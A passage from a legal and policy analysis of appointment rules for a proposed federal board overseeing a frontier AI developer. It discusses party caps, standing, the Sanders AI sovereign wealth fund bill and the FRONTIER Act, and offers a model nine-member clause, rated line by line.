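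The result is useful to a drafter but does not bind other courts, because the governor conceded the point before any court had fully decided it. As the advocacy group Public Citizen had explained in a brief, the major-party rule shut out about a quarter of the state's citizens unless they joined one of two parties, whereas a bare-majority cap alone disqualifies nobody outright. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also distinguished the two rules in a separate opinion that Oyez summarizes. This difference is another reason for Congress to cap each party's share of the AI board rather than reserve seats for Democrats and Republicans.

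A First Amendment challenge to a cap on how many AI board members can belong to one party would probably fail. The Supreme Court has long let governments consider party when filling policymaking posts, and members who decide how to release a powerful model plainly make policy. The challenger would also struggle to prove standing. The plaintiff in *Carney v. Adams* could apply for a judgeship, but nobody can formally apply to be a presidential nominee, so a Republican engineer would need evidence that the President would have chosen her without the cap.

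### Who could enforce the clause

Now suppose the President appoints a sixth Republican to a nine-seat board with a cap of five, and the Senate confirms him. Someone who sues to have the appointment declared unlawful wants the court to apply the clause, so the problem of proving that the limit changed the President's choice does not come up. The person suing still needs an injury:

| Person suing | Possible injury | Main difficulty |
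|---|---|---|
| A private developer that the board orders to withdraw a model | Lost business | The court may fix the board's membership but let the order stand |
| A customer to whom the board refuses access | Loss of the service | The board may have lawful reasons for refusing |
| A former member who claims the seat | Loss of the post and salary | The President can dismiss members at will |
| A senator who voted against the nominee | Usually none of the senator's own | Courts expect senators to use their political powers |
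| A citizen who uses the developer's models | Usually none beyond what everyone shares | Courts do not hear general complaints about government |

Since at least 1937, citizens with no personal stake in an appointment have been unable to challenge it in court. That year, the Supreme Court turned away a lawyer who argued that Justice Hugo Black was ineligible for his seat, because the lawyer had only the interest that every citizen has.

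A company with an order against it has a much better chance, and Wyden was counting on such companies when he warned the FCC. But if the government owned the developer, the board would control the developer's lawyers and could stop them from suing. Customers, competitors or dismissed employees might then be the only people outside the government with an injury that would let them sue. Congress could clarify their position by giving people directly affected by the board's decisions an express right to challenge a member's eligibility, but it cannot give standing to someone who has suffered no injury.

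Rival claims to a seat used to provide another ground for suing. In *Staebler v. Carter* (1979), an FEC commissioner whose term had expired sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia after President Carter gave the seat to John McGarry. The court considered whether the seat had been vacant when Carter filled it, and ruled for Carter. A displaced AI board member could bring a similar case, but since *Slaughter* the President could respond by dismissing that member.

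In any of these cases, the Justice Department would probably defend the appointment by arguing that the party limit is unconstitutional. It would not need to show an injury, because only the person who sues must have standing. If supporters of the AI board sued to enforce the limit, their suit could therefore produce the ruling on its validity that the NRA defendants failed to get, and the court might strike the limit down.

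A lawsuit would not fill empty seats. If the President dismissed every Democrat and nominated no replacements, he would not violate the cap, and a court would almost certainly refuse to order him to nominate anyone.

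## Assemble and test a full clause for an AI board

No current bill appears to put a federal board in direct charge of a frontier AI developer. The closest is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, eleven days before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The bill contains each kind of requirement discussed so far, which makes it a useful first draft to criticize.

### The Sanders commission

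According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the public would acquire half of each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote those shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives the commission seven members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and sets a separate rule for each seat:

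| Seat | Required background | Who sends the President a list of names |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | None | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | None | Speaker of the House |
| Labor | "A representative of labor interests" | Senate majority leader |
| Finance | Experience managing a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | Speaker of the House |
| AI | Experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems | Senate majority leader |
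| Privacy | Experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Security | "A representative of public safety or national security interests" | Senate majority leader |

Only one of the seven members would have to know anything about AI, and that member might not need to know much, since "deployment" could cover introducing a chatbot at an insurance company as a manager. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes this seat as representing "AI safety expertise", but the bill doesn't require such expertise. The requirement for the security seat is even weaker, since a person can represent an interest without having worked in the field.

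The commission would also choose "qualified individuals" as directors of each AI company, as many as the commission's shares entitled it to elect, but the bill does not define "qualified". A drafter who wants experts to make decisions about models should apply the expertise requirement to whoever makes those decisions.

The lists are the bill's most serious constitutional problem. The President must choose every commissioner from names that the Senate majority leader or the Speaker supplies, and the bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send one name. After *Buckley v. Valeo*, a court would probably treat that as an appointment by Congress. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the bill only requires that the minority's senior committee members be consulted on five of the seven seats. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so two Democrats would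 then compile every list for a Republican President.

Three other provisions need changing:

- The President could dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the wording that the Supreme Court refused to enforce for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Slaughter*.
- Nobody could join who had worked for a covered AI company in the previous two years. The definition covers companies with over $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics, so the bar would exclude recent staff of chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI developers.
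- No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the bill sets no quorum. Bednar and Phillips explain that the common-law default is a majority of the members, and that a majority of those present can then act. Four members of one party could therefore meet alone, and three of them could decide how to vote shares that Sanders's office values at $7 trillion.

The bill has little prospect of passing soon. As of August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee.

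### Advisory commissions and single regulators

Congress has more freedom when a commission only gives advice, and earlier AI proposals used that freedom. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have created a 20-member commission in the legislative branch to recommend how to regulate AI. Congressional leaders would have chosen twelve members. The President would have chosen the other eight, including four from lists that the opposition's leaders supplied. Each party would have had ten members.

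Every member needed a "demonstrated background" in at least one of four areas: computer science or AI, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, including national security. No single background could account for a majority. That rule would have kept computer scientists from dominating the commission, though it also meant they could be outvoted on technical questions. The balance was sensible for a commission that was to write reports, but a board that must decide on a deadline whether a model is safe to release has a greater need for members who can interpret the test results.

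Later proposals also call for advisory commissions. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission* describes a 2026 bill under which congressional leaders would appoint ten members, some legislators and the others experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called in October for a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, citing the inquiry after the September 11 attacks as a precedent. Neither body could issue orders to AI developers, so neither is a safe model for the AI board's appointment rules.

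The strongest AI bills of late 2026 would give regulatory power to a government department instead of a board. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave most of the work to an Under Secretary for AI Security, including licensing the organizations that assess developers. It defined the Under Secretary only as someone the Commerce Secretary appoints. It was stricter about private inspectors. Organizations applying for a license had to describe their staff's technical qualifications, and a developer's auditor needed experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety.

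The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the Senate confirms all the other Under Secretaries of Commerce. It attributed the difference to a change of title, since the previous draft gave similar duties to a director whom the Secretary would appoint. An official who answers to the Secretary would probably be an inferior officer, so Congress could add an experience requirement for that position with less constitutional risk than for members of the AI board.

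### A model clause for nine members

The following clause is meant to seat three members with technical experience, two with national-security experience and four others. It uses the definitions drafted earlier for both kinds of experience and for party ties.

> (a) The Board has nine members, each a citizen of the United States, whom the President shall appoint by and with the advice and consent of the Senate. No person may serve as an acting member.
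>
> (b) No appointment may leave the Board with more than six members who lack technical experience.
>
> (c) No appointment may leave the Board with more than seven members who lack national-security experience. One member may count toward both (b) and (c).
>
> (d) No appointment may leave the Board with more than five members who count toward the same political party.
>
> (e) Within 90 days of taking office, a member shall sell all shares and options in frontier AI developers. Until then, the member may not vote on matters affecting those developers.
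>
> (f) The Board may approve the training or release of a model only if at least six members vote on it. A majority of the members in office may pause or withdraw a model.
>
> (g) While fewer than three members have technical experience, the Board may not approve a model until the expert panel has published its advice or 30 days have passed since the Board asked for it.
>
> (h) The Board may not delegate an approval under (f). Any four members may require the full Board to review any delegated decision.
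>
> (i) If a court holds (b), (c) or (d) invalid, the rest of this section remains in force, and the President should still consider the invalid requirement when choosing nominees.

Three technical members out of nine is a smaller share than the four out of seven suggested earlier. It gives the President more choice in whom to appoint, but six members without technical experience could outvote the three who have it. A sponsor who wants a technical majority can change "six" in line (b) to "four".

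The table rates each line, followed by four additions that sponsors might want to borrow from the Sanders bill:

| Line | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Appointment, citizenship, no acting members | Well supported | It follows the Appointments Clause, and Congress requires citizenship for other posts |
| (b) Technical experience | Well supported under *Myers* | The experience matches the board's duties and leaves a real choice |
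| (c) National-security experience | Well supported under *Myers* | Congress requires similar experience of intelligence and nuclear officials |
| (d) Party limit | Contestable | Its relevance is disputed, and *Slaughter* stresses the President's need for people he can work with |
| (e) Sale of shares | Well supported | It regulates conduct in office and leaves the choice of nominee alone |
| (f) Six votes cast for an approval | Well supported alone | Congress often sets quorums, but with (d) this one puts pressure on the President's choices |
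| (g) Advice when experts are missing | Contestable | It limits the board's powers, but a challenger could call it a penalty for the President's choices |
| (h) Limits on delegation | Well supported | The FTC has had a similar review rule since 1961 |
| (i) Severability | Well supported | Courts usually try to save the rest of a statute anyway |
| Addition: mandatory lists from congressional leaders | Likely to fail | Congress would control who is eligible |
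| Addition: removal only for cause | Likely to fail | *Slaughter* |
| Addition: two-year bar on AI company staff | Contestable | It excludes many of the best-qualified candidates |
| Addition: a 30-day deadline for nominations | Contestable | A court is unlikely to order a President to nominate anyone |

The ratings for (b) and (c) depend on courts continuing to follow *Myers*. Both would fail, along with (d), under Justice Kennedy's approach. No wording can remove that risk while the members remain principal officers.

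Line (a) deals with how Cameron Hamilton first came to run the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), as an acting head who did not have to meet the statutory requirement. Bednar and Phillips note that Congress has not let acting officials run independent commissions. It makes sense to repeat that rule here because opponents could dispute whether a board in charge of a company counts as such a commission. A President could still make a temporary appointment during a long Senate recess, but the appointee would have to satisfy lines (b) to (d).

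The six in line (f) matters because it is one more than the party limit. If one party holds all five seats it is allowed, those members can supervise the company and withdraw a model, but they can't approve a new one without someone from outside the party, who may be an agreeable independent. The rule also lets four members outside the party block an approval by staying away, as legislators sometimes do. A drafter could reduce that danger by counting anyone who received proper notice of the meeting, but that would also remove the outsiders' leverage.

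Line (f) also makes it easier to stop a model than to approve one, which suits a board mainly worried about dangerous releases. But if dismissals left only two members, those two could withdraw a developer's most widely used model, and hospitals or companies that depended on it might lose access the same day. Congress could limit such an order to 60 days unless a larger number of members renewed it.

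Line (h) responds to events at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where one remaining member has used the whole commission's powers by delegation. Its second sentence adapts the FTC's 1961 reorganization plan, which let a majority of the commission "less one member" call up a delegated decision for review. On a five-member commission that meant two votes, matching the number of seats left for people outside the largest party. President Kennedy explained that this protected the bipartisan idea behind the statute. On a nine-member board the same formula gives four votes, which matches the number of seats left when one party holds its maximum, but the protection disappears if those four seats are empty.

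### How reasonable requirements leave 24 people

A sponsor might reject the division into seats and ask why every member shouldn't meet every standard. The answer is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 specialists in the United States have the required technical experience, and that each percentage below applies to the people who passed the previous test:

| Requirement for every member | Share who pass | People left |
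|---|---|---|
| Technical experience | – | 5,000 |
| Citizenship | 50% | 2,500 |
| Ability to get a security clearance | 80% | 2,000 |
| No shares in AI developers, or willingness to sell them | 30% | 600 |
| No ties to the party that has reached its limit | 40% | 240 |
| Long executive experience | 10% | 24 |

None of these requirements looks extreme by itself, since even the strictest would leave 500 of the 5,000 specialists. Together they leave 24 people for nine seats, fewer than three per seat, and some of those people may not want to move to Washington. A challenger could probably name all 24 in a brief and draw a strong comparison with legislative designation.

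The true figure could be lower because the requirements are related. Specialists with long executive experience often hold the most shares. If only 10 percent of them would sell, instead of the 30 percent assumed for specialists generally, eight people would remain. A drafter who multiplies averages from separate surveys would miss this, so it is better to list real people who might serve and check each one against the whole clause.

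The calculation also helps identify which changes are worth making. Dropping the executive requirement would raise the total from 24 to 240. Tax relief that persuaded 45 percent of the remaining specialists to sell their shares, instead of 30 percent, would raise it from 24 to 36. Dropping the clearance requirement would raise it only from 24 to 30, though a sponsor might well spend weeks arguing about clearances because they sound more important.

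The model clause spreads the requirements over different seats and makes neither a clearance nor executive experience a condition of appointment. Suppose that, in addition, 20,000 citizens have the required national-security experience and 90 percent of them own no shares in AI developers or would sell them. These figures are invented too:

| Seats | Starting group | After citizenship and sale of shares | If one party has reached its limit |
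|---|---|---|---|
| 3 technical | 5,000 | 750 | 300 |
| 2 national-security | 20,000 | 18,000 | 7,200 |
| 4 general | All adults | Over 200 million | Tens of millions |

The President now has about 100 candidates for each technical seat even in the worst case, where he has already used up his party's five places and only 300 specialists are eligible. He can avoid this by filling the technical seats first, when all 750 specialists are eligible, and meeting the party limit later with general members, for whom he has millions of candidates. A government lawyer defending the clause could fairly say that the shortage resulted from the order of appointments, which the President controls.

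If the requirements are spread across the members, the technical members may never have run an organization, the security members may not understand the models, and each group has to trust the other's judgment on some questions. But the board can hire a chief executive with management experience, and its members can learn from one another. That seems better than searching for nine people who each have all of these skills.

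### Devices to fall back on

Lines (f) to (i) are included partly because courts might strike down the earlier lines. Congress has other devices that constrain the President's choice less, and a drafter can combine several.

**Advisory wording** is the safest legally. Even a court that adopted Kennedy's view would have little reason to object to a statute saying that the President "should" choose people with a record in AI safety. Such wording works best as a fallback if a mandatory requirement fails, as in line (i). Most Presidents have obeyed binding rules, and a sponsor who begins with advisory wording gives up the chance of that compliance.

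**A statement of fitness** would require the President to explain in writing how each nominee meets the experience standard. He would write it after making his choice, so it interferes less than a rule about whom he may consult. He might still object to justifying a nomination. The statement could also be empty, because a single sentence like the Department of Homeland Security's assurance about Hamilton would satisfy a vaguely worded duty. The statute should require the statement to list specific jobs, dates and projects, and it could put the duty on the nominee, who already has to file financial disclosures.

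**Non-binding lists of candidates** could help a President who wants qualified people and doesn't know where to find them. Scientific societies, former officials or congressional leaders could send names. Letting the President choose someone else removes the constitutional problem with the Sanders bill, but also most of the pressure on him. A list would still make it harder for him to claim that no qualified person from outside his party would serve, particularly if everyone on it has publicly agreed to accept the job. The compilers may favor their friends or people from the companies that fund them, so the statute should require them to publish their reasons and financial ties.

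**An expert panel** brings knowledge into the decision without restricting who makes it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provided for panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking inspectors' licenses. An AI board could have a panel examine the tests of a new model and publish its opinion before the board votes.

A President who appoints the members of such a panel can fire them all. PYMNTS reported that President Trump fired the entire National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, on the day legislators introduced a large AI bill that would have given the foundation new work. Congress can protect the AI board's panel by placing it in the legislative branch, where the 2023 bill would have put its commission, and by choosing all the members itself. *Buckley* allows this as long as the panel only investigates and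 advises. If the board needed the panel's approval, the panel would hold real power over the developer, and Congress could no longer choose its members. Line (g) therefore lets the board go ahead after 30 days even if the panel has not answered.

The panel could not do its job without access to the models and test results. Congress would have to require the board to provide them and specify how the panel should handle trade secrets and classified material. A President could still direct the board to refuse, and a dispute over documents might last longer than the 30 days. Congress could start the 30 days only when the panel has received the material, but the panel could then delay a vote by asking for more.

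A quorum that requires members of more than one party is the strongest of these devices because it gives the President a practical reason to nominate someone from outside his own party. It is also the easiest to use against the board, since he can prevent a quorum by leaving the outside seats empty. Line (f) therefore applies only to approvals, not to emergencies.

If a court strikes down the party limit, it would probably also strike down a quorum rule that mentions parties, because it could see both as ways of forcing the President to appoint opponents. Line (f) mentions only a number, so it should remain in force. But without the party limit, all six members voting could belong to the same party, and line (f) would then guarantee only that more people took part.

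**A severability clause** is useful mainly for settling what should happen to the board's powers if a court strikes down a requirement. Congress might be willing to let the board continue without a party limit, but not to let it approve models without technical members. A general statement that the rest of the Act survives would not distinguish between the two.

A severability clause also has no effect until a court rules. The more likely danger is that the President treats the technical requirement as advisory, the Senate confirms his nominees, and nobody with standing sues. Line (g) covers that case because it depends on who is on the board. The President can still nominate anyone, but if fewer than three members have technical experience, the board must get the panel's advice, whether the shortfall comes from a court ruling, a vacancy or a President who ignored the requirement.

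Someone would have to decide whether the members' experience counts, and the board could just declare that three of them qualify. To make that harder, the statute could require the board to publish each member's qualifying work before it votes on a model. A customer or competitor injured by the approval could then challenge it in court. The judge would only need to decide whether the board followed the required procedure, and could set the approval aside without removing anyone from office.
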